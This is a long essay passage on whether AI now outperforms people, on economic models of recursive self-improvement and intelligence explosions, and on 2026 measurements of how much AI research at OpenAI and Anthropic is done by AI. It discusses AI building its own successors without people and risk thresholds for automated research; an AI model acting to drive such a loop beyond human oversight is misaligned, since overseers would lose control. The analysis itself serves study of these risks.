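The Riemann proof allows a cleaner comparison because a computer could check one part of the work but not the other. A kernel verified all 17 million lines of the formal proof. The explanation for human readers had to be clear, which a kernel can't check. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Alpöge's attempt at an explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". His later comments left Defector unsure whether the page count was a joke. Both parts dealt with the same subject and were equally difficult, yet the checkable part went far better. Within days, Sernau's group had also shortened the formal proof more than two-hundredfold, which is another result a computer can check. This is only one case, and a proof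 that long would be hard for anybody to explain. Still, it counts against the idea that raw intelligence was all that mathematics needed.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI's skill extends beyond work that a computer can check. Riemer and Peter, who are not AI enthusiasts, grant that AI will outperform nearly all of us at explaining a diagnosis with empathy, which no computer can grade. But outperforming nearly everyone doesn't meet Good's criterion, which requires machines to outperform even the best people.

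Even in mathematics, a computer can check an answer only after someone translates the question into Lean, and the translation can go wrong. In late November an engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. It soon reported more than 2,600 solutions, but according to Tom's Guide (*AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*), some were valid proofs of badly translated questions. The same month, Anthropic posted a proof of a major conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations and disclosed that only AI readers had judged whether the Lean version matched the conjecture. If people leave that judgment to machines as well, a computer check will be weaker evidence than it was for the Riemann hypothesis.

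### No single ladder

If a machine ranked above the best person at every intellectual task, we could say that it had surpassed people without putting mathematics and poetry on a common scale. Riemer and Peter objected to the word "surpass" because there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb. They are right, but the criterion doesn't need one. An athlete who runs faster, jumps higher and throws farther than everybody else is the best, and nobody has to decide how many seconds in the 100 metres are worth a centimetre in the high jump. The decathlon needs a points table only because its competitors win different events.

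AI currently does better than people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others, so an overall verdict depends on how much weight each task gets, and people can reasonably weight them differently. Someone who cares most about mathematics will already rank AI first. Riemer and Peter's objection works well against anyone who calls today's AI smarter than people without qualification.

The softer wording, "practically every field", is also a problem because the number of fields depends on how they are divided. Someone who counted mathematics as sixty fields and all of literature as one could make AI's lead look enormous. The remedy is to agree on a list of tasks before knowing how well machines will do on them.

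### Ten tasks set in advance

The oldest test of this is the Turing test. Seth calls it a test of "human gullibility" and says that what it takes to convince people keeps changing. The Riemann hypothesis was a better marker, though it is only one task in one field. Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named it in advance as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can accuse AI companies of choosing it because it turned out to be easy.

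In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage drew up a broader list of ten tasks for AI, as part of a bet that runs until the end of 2027. The three that Live Science mentions are writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Another is turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

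In the summer of 2026, Marcus thought AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in the bet. The autumn's mathematics doesn't affect the screenplay or the legal brief, but it strengthens the case for the other two tasks, formal proof and discovery. AI has now written formal proofs on a scale no person could match, but most were proofs of its own results, and the task requires it to handle whatever people have published. The discovery task is harder to settle. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but proving that a strip is free of zeros at every height is the kind of result that wins an equivalent prize. The bet also requires little or no human involvement, which rules out the Riemann proof and possibly the strip result, since that took more than one prompt.

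If Brundage got the benefit of every doubt, the count would rise from two to four. More proofs won't raise it much further. The screenplay in particular needs human judges, so even if an AI wrote a very good one, Marcus and Brundage could disagree about whether it deserved an Oscar.

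## When self-improving AI would speed up without limit, and when it would slow down

Designing better AI is the intellectual task that matters most for the singularity, because a machine that outdoes everyone at it could build its own successor, which might then do the same. If a machine outdoes everyone only at chess, human engineers still have to build the next chess machine. To meet the self-improvement criterion, each round of improvement also has to speed up the next.

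### Good's argument, step by step

The idea comes from a short passage in a paper that is largely about how the brain works. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that such a machine would contain vast artificial neural circuits, and that later machines would all be the work of ultraintelligent ones. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
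2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage. Good thought the machine would probably arrive before 2000.

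Steps 1 to 3 are sound, given the definition. If people built the first such machine, it could design something better than itself, because it would be better than they are at design. But step 4 requires the improvements to continue without shrinking. If the second machine were 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second, and so on, the improvements would soon become negligible.

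### The assumption that carries the weight

In 2010 the philosopher Chalmers restated the argument so that opponents could say exactly which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban intervenes.

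His main reasons for the first premise are that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on people making AI by a method they can improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce greater intelligence by getting better at it. Engineers can improve a learning algorithm, and today's AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks safer now than it did in 2010.

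The third premise, Good's fourth step, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each gain then makes the next one at least as easy. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the one that started the process. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow.

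Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person of the time, who invented nothing comparable. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design skill rather than intelligence.

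Thorstad is right that the example proves little. But Chalmers's argument doesn't have to be about intelligence, because it works for any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at programming. Whether other abilities, such as scientific judgment, would rise along with it is a separate question. Either way, someone has to measure the returns, and economists have a standard way of doing that.

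### One equation with three outcomes

Economists led by Philippe Aghion reduced Good's argument to a single equation in 2019, as Tom Davidson and his co-authors recall in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If S is the quality of AI software, one can write it as

dS/dt = S^(1−β),

where β measures diminishing returns. It has the same form as Roodman's equation for world output, with −β in place of his B. The percentage growth rate is S^(−β). Whenever S doubles, that rate rises if β is negative, stays the same if β is zero and falls if β is positive.

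The table starts S at 1, with a unit of time long enough for S to double at its starting speed.

| Time | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 22,026 | 36 |

Growth is hyperbolic in the left column and exponential in the middle one. In the right column, software never stops improving, but by time 10 its percentage growth rate has fallen to a sixth of its starting value.

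The β in this equation combines two opposing effects: ideas for better software get harder to find, but better software can also increase research effort. Let R be research effort and βS the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so that dS/dt = R × S^(1−βS). If a fixed number of people do the research, R is constant, and growth slows for any βS above zero. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, giving dS/dt = S^(2−βS). The combined β is therefore βS − 1, which is negative when βS is below 1.

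*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (80,000 Hours) states the same condition as whether algorithms at least double in quality when researchers double their effort with the same number of chips. This depends on the return to research, 1/βS, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total effort. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1.39. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a closely related measure at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both central figures are above 1, but Tadepalli's range allows all three outcomes in the table.

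### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. They have an idea, test it and train a new model, which then helps with the next idea. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

In a classic example, computers double in speed every two years. Once AIs do the engineering, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, just as Scott Alexander's imaginary population reaches infinity in a finite time. But if each round of improvement takes at least, say, a month, at most 48 rounds fit into four years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become.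 Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay in the loop prevents the explosion to infinity in their models.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord describes a system whose gain in each round is the square of its current level. If the rounds have a fixed length, the system's growth rate keeps rising but its level never reaches infinity. If improvement were continuous, the level would reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds almost to nothing, so he considers growth that accelerates but stays finite the normal result when returns are high enough. Such growth would still count as an intelligence explosion.

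### Adding up the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines four ways for AI to help produce more AI. AI workers can produce ordinary goods and services, and some of the income pays for more chips. They can improve the software, so that the same chips run more AI workers. They can design better chips. They can also do research in other fields, which makes the whole economy more productive and pays for more chips.

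Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1.

- fY, fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that AI does in ordinary production, software research, chip (hardware) research and general research.
- βS, βH and βA measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in the three kinds of research.
- α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1−α is labour's share. Dividing by it allows for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy can afford, which raise output again.

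Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Each term is the percentage that one loop then adds to AI labour. If the four terms add up to more than 1%, each round of growth leads to a larger percentage increase in the next.

Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at only 13% when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere. The multipliers on the four shares must then add up to 1/0.13, or about 7.7, and we can roughly estimate each one. Ordinary production has a multiplier of exactly 1. For chips, 80,000 Hours reports that from 1971 to 2011 investment rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled about twenty times while investment doubled just over four times, a return of nearly 5. Tadepalli's figure for software is 1.07, which leaves about 0.8 for general research.

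| Share of tasks AI does | Production | Software | Chips | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.40 |

In a simulation of the last case, Davidson and colleagues found that output reached infinity within six years.

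Chips supply more than 60% of the sum behind the 13% threshold. If their return fell from nearly 5 to 1, the threshold would rise to about 26% of tasks everywhere. In the six-year case, chips hardly matter, and the result depends on the return to software research. That return must be above 1 if AI automates only software research, but about two-thirds is enough if 5% of tasks elsewhere are automated too. AI must still do nearly all the software research, because if it did only half, the sum would fall to about 0.87, below the required 1.

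All three cases also assume that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Davidson and colleagues say that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth, and their strength has changed since then.

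His first, which he adapts from Vinge's remark about a dog's mind, is that speed isn't intelligence. Tadepalli makes a similar complaint about economists' usual models, which imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a serious problem for any model that counts AI workers but ignores how able they are. But speed matters a great deal once a machine can do the research.

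Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point. He is probably right, but as Kendiukhov pointed out, self-improvement can begin before machines match people. Whether it becomes explosive depends only on how much of the research AI does and how much progress that research yields.

One of the strongest arguments, in his view, is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had learned to recognise speech, but that hadn't helped anyone improve neural networks. People, too, find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. This argument was strong when each AI system did one narrow task, but it is weaker now that language models write much of the code for their successors. People still make many of the important decisions, though.

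Walsh also argues that intelligence may have a ceiling, and that some problems are so hard that even exponentially better computers can't solve them. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the ceiling. Nobody has shown that building better AI is one of those very hard problems, and Walsh grants that programs often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case.

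Diminishing returns could also slow self-improvement. Walsh notes that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a machine can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. Thorstad gives evidence of diminishing returns in other fields. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the problem, just as a fisherman who has caught the easy fish waits longer for the next one however skilled he is.

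His other main example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and companies had to spend vastly more to keep the doublings going. But essentially the same history gives chips a return of nearly 5, because computing power grew far faster than the research effort behind it, even though each doubling took more effort than the last. If better chips could have supplied the extra researchers, they would have supplied many times the number needed. Diminishing returns stop an explosion only when they outweigh the extra researchers that each advance provides.

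Thorstad has a better argument about the future of chips. Transistors are now so small that heat and the size of atoms limit further shrinking, and new factories cost billions. The return of nearly 5 comes from decades of progress that may not be repeated.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chip of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as the best of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains. This is a good argument against forecasts that extend hardware trends and treat the result as intelligence. Davidson's model avoids the problem by measuring how much research AI can do per chip. But as Ord says, this means it describes an explosion of labour instead of intelligence. Millions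 of researchers of fixed ability could speed up science enormously without amounting to AI++.

Thorstad's most general point is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. The original singularity hypothesis requires machines to become many times more intelligent than people without the process slowing down. Historical estimates of research returns can't support that, because they come from a small part of that increase.

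### Bottlenecks in chips, experiments and human work

A bottleneck can stop an intelligence explosion even if ideas remain easy to find. Thorstad gives the example of a program in which nine-tenths of the running time is eliminated and the rest stays the same. The program then runs only ten times faster.

Computing power is one possible bottleneck. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, and AI can't suddenly build all of these thousands of times faster. The usual reply is that software can improve without new chips. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, while the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. But developing better software also takes experiments, which would have to run on the existing chips, so computing power could still limit progress.

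Researchers learn whether an idea works by training models with it, so a million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for the same machines. Tadepalli acknowledges that his calculation leaves this out. One can reply that better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each small experiment needs. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing on the largest models won't take less compute if companies keep making those models larger. Long training runs also limit how short Ord's generation time can get. 80,000 Hours says that, for this reason, few people still expect an explosion overnight, though many think it could take months.

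The remaining bottleneck is work that only people can do. If AI research needs both coding and judgment, and AI supplies only the coding, more coding soon stops helping. The size of the bottleneck depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it can't at all, AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise research output at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example, because people move to the remaining tenth. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold, even if only people can ever do that last tenth. Because the limits differ so much, arguments about bottlenecks are of little use without an estimate of substitution.

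Tadepalli then asks whether AI could keep raising the limit by taking over more tasks. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per chip. An explosion needs good returns on both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, AI has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the required 1, and the return on efficiency at 1.07. When he varies the estimates within their ranges, 49% of his simulations produce an explosion.

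That figure is best read as meaning that nobody knows yet. The simulations produced no explosions when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range but produced them 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth, and existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten. Davidson and his co-authors agree with Tadepalli that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The critics are right that one hard-to-automate task could hold everything up, but nobody has shown which task it would be.

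### Crossing the threshold without noticing

In these models the explosion begins when the sum of the loops passes 1, but growth does not jump at that point. An economy that grows by 3% a year and has just crossed the threshold, with β = −0.1, would take 333 years to reach infinite output. Its output would first double after about 22 years, compared with 23 at a steady 3%, and it would then be growing by 3.2% a year. Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to explode when the sum is only slightly above 1.

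Even a quick explosion looks ordinary at first. In an example that Li and colleagues don't intend as a forecast, software starts improving at a rate that would double it about every 4.5 months. Because growth accelerates, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, and the software reaches infinity in about 17 months. An observer could easily attribute the faster first doubling to a few months of unusually good progress.

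They also calculate how soon an observer could tell such growth from a steady exponential. Suppose every improvement makes software 10% better, and the observer sees each one arrive and already knows the normal pace. By their formula, the observer needs about 29 improvements to be right 95% of the time. By then, software would be about 15 times better, and about 11 of the 17 months would have passed. Real observers see much less, because companies keep many improvements secret and nobody agrees on what counts as one. The singularity, in this sense, could therefore begin months before any public graph stopped looking exponential.

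AI could greatly speed up growth without reaching the threshold for an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that AI would double the economy's long-run growth rate by doing 8% of tasks, well short of the 13% needed for an explosion. The effect is so strong because each gain leads to further gains even below the threshold. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original gain, and if each is nine-tenths the size, the total is ten times the original gain. 80,000 Hours cites Davidson's estimate from March 2025 that an explosion in software would most likely fit three years of progress into one before it ran out.

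AI companies could also cross the threshold and later fall back. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a research method with a limited supply of improvements, which get harder to find as the supply runs down. Progress can speed up sharply for a while and then slow near the limit, unless a new method raises the limit. If AI research works like that, somebody could correctly report that self-improvement had passed the threshold and still be wrong to expect a singularity.

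## How much of AI research AI does now

AI would have to do nearly all AI research to set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much it already does, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring the effect. The figures range from almost none to nearly all, because research includes tasks as different as watching a training run overnight and deciding what the next model should be.

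### From tool to closed loop

Four stages lie between an ordinary tool and a loop that runs by itself, and a different observation would mark each one.

| Stage | What would mark it |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up tasks | Researchers with AI finish the same work sooner than equally good researchers without it |
| AI carries out whole projects | Someone sets a goal, and days or weeks later AI returns a result that others can build on without repairing it |
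| AI chooses the research | The main ideas in a new model come from AI, and results get worse when researchers overrule it |
| AI builds its successor without people | A company leaves a whole model generation to AI, and the new model comes at least as soon and is at least as good |

The stages can overlap, since an AI might be good at choosing experiments long before anyone would trust it with a month-long project. The AI Futures Project's automated coder belongs roughly to the second stage, and its superhuman researcher would make the fourth possible. Progress could speed up a good deal during the first stage, while people still make every decision.

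### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon shows how far AI has moved from speeding up tasks towards carrying out projects. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person with the relevant expertise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how METR timed people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

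In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months, so the recent pace is somewhat faster than the average. The comparison is rough because METR used newer and harder tasks for the latest figure.

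A 27-hour task takes more than three working days, approaching the length of a small project. But the tasks have answers a computer can mark, most involve software, and the model fails half of them. A researcher who delegated such work would still have to check all of it.

AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday research than on METR's tests, as Naam pointed out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. So the 50% horizon in OpenAI's research is a few hours, about a tenth of what the best models reach on METR's tests. METR's tasks come with everything the model needs to know, while a researcher's request probably often depends on old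 code or a colleague's recent decision.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, except for two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

| Task | Agents finish it unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
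| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

Agents do well at examining something and reporting on it, and badly at building something that other people's work will depend on. Broader categories show the same pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

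OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate. The trend could also understate the improvement, because researchers who have come to trust agents may give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate.

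Use of agents has grown even faster than their success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median researcher who used them spent more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By then agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May. These figures measure effort, so they include work by agents that failed.

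### Who has the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on later phases of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

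This is the closest thing to direct evidence about the third stage, but it comes from a few people judging their own contributions. It does show a change within about two months in one part of the work.

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which tests skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

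*TasteVal* weakens the previous section's argument that a million AI researchers would have to queue for the same chips. If AI gets more than twice as much out of each experiment, it needs less than half the computing for the same results. OpenAI's staff, however, say that agents still lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone tries it on a larger scale. These findings can both be true, because the *TasteVal* tasks came with a goal and didn't test whether Opus 5.5 could judge if that goal was worth a month of a company's computing. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was rare among agents' jobs, although this may partly be because researchers seldom ask for it.

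### Why 80% of the code is not five times the speed

According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its software. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

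According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. Compilers, which translate programming languages into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all machine code for decades. They made programmers far more productive, but nobody could work out how much more from their share of the code.

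Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours nearly free. The other 20 hours still need people, so the project takes 20 hours and goes five times as fast. As with Thorstad's computer program, the part that stays the same sets the limit. In general, if AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI can do 80 hours of a 100-hour project, doing that part ten times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes the project 4.8 times as fast. The limit is five times, because the other 20 hours still take as long as before. To raise the limit to ten times, AI would have to take on 10 of those 20 hours.

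If Claude writes 80% of the code, research speeds up less than fivefold, because writing code is only part of research. If researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI saved them 80% of that time, 60 of every 100 hours of work would remain, and the speed-up would be less than 1.7 times.

The limit is looser when extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, as when researchers test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this to estimate what eight times as much code is worth. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the steps show how much a headline number can shrink:

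1. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a gain in research output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.
2. AI may use more lines than people to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. A correction for this, together with the assumption that AI helps less with the most important code, brings the gain down to about 2.
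3. Research also needs computing power. On an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the whole of research about 1.8 times. Doubling its speed would take a gain of about 3.5.

Kwa also argues against a strict bottleneck. If every extra line of code needed a matching amount of other work, researchers who used to split their time evenly could at most double their code, by spending all their time on the other work. They produced eight times as much. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code has little value. Kwa thinks both are true to some extent, and mentions colleagues at METR who build web tools they would never have written by hand. His best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. This excludes any help AI gives with the rest of the job, which would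 raise the figure.

### What researchers say about themselves

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, users of its most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

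Even the median answer in Anthropic's March survey, that AI made staff four times as productive, met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having all technical staff work at four times their normal speed in everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes that as very unlikely.

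People give lower figures when asked about value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If a team of 60 with agents gets as much done as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That assumes output rises in proportion to headcount, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically, but 1.7 is still far below 12.

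A controlled experiment would be better evidence than any survey. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI (METR 2026). One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This reluctance shows that AI has become hard to give up, but it has also undermined the best method for measuring how much AI helps.

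### Whether progress itself has sped up

All of these figures concern the inputs to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to assess research output from inside a company. Between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

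The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

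More computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, can't account for the faster progress unless its growth also sped up. The amount Anthropic uses was already growing before October 2025, and METR is confident that the computing used for training did not start growing faster in a way that would explain the change.

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (the original 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. METR is less sure about the first months, when other causes probably played a large part.

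The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because of the same change in training that sped up OpenAI's a year earlier, rather than because of coding agents. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which train heavily on checkable problems and work through each one in writing before they answer. OpenAI's models then began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited the 2024 jump to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

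The earlier jump is fairly well established. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures of AI ability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch could not identify the cause, because in the same few months companies had also begun to use more computing power to run models and in the later phases of training.

This explanation makes the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI less puzzling. The Russian report says that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. But Epoch's estimate starts after OpenAI's jump, while METR's baseline for Anthropic is mostly from before Anthropic's jump. If OpenAI compared the past year with the time before reasoning models, it would probably also find that progress had at least doubled in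 speed.

METR can reply that it has seen evidence nostalgebraist hasn't, and that it already allows for other causes in late 2025. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. A single improvement in training would raise the speed of progress only once, while a growing contribution from AI should keep raising it. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. The change is in the direction METR would expect, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

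Outsiders can't take the argument much further because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. So there is good reason to believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker public evidence about how much of the speedup was caused by AI.

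### An early loop or better tools

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as an early loop. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet this condition. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

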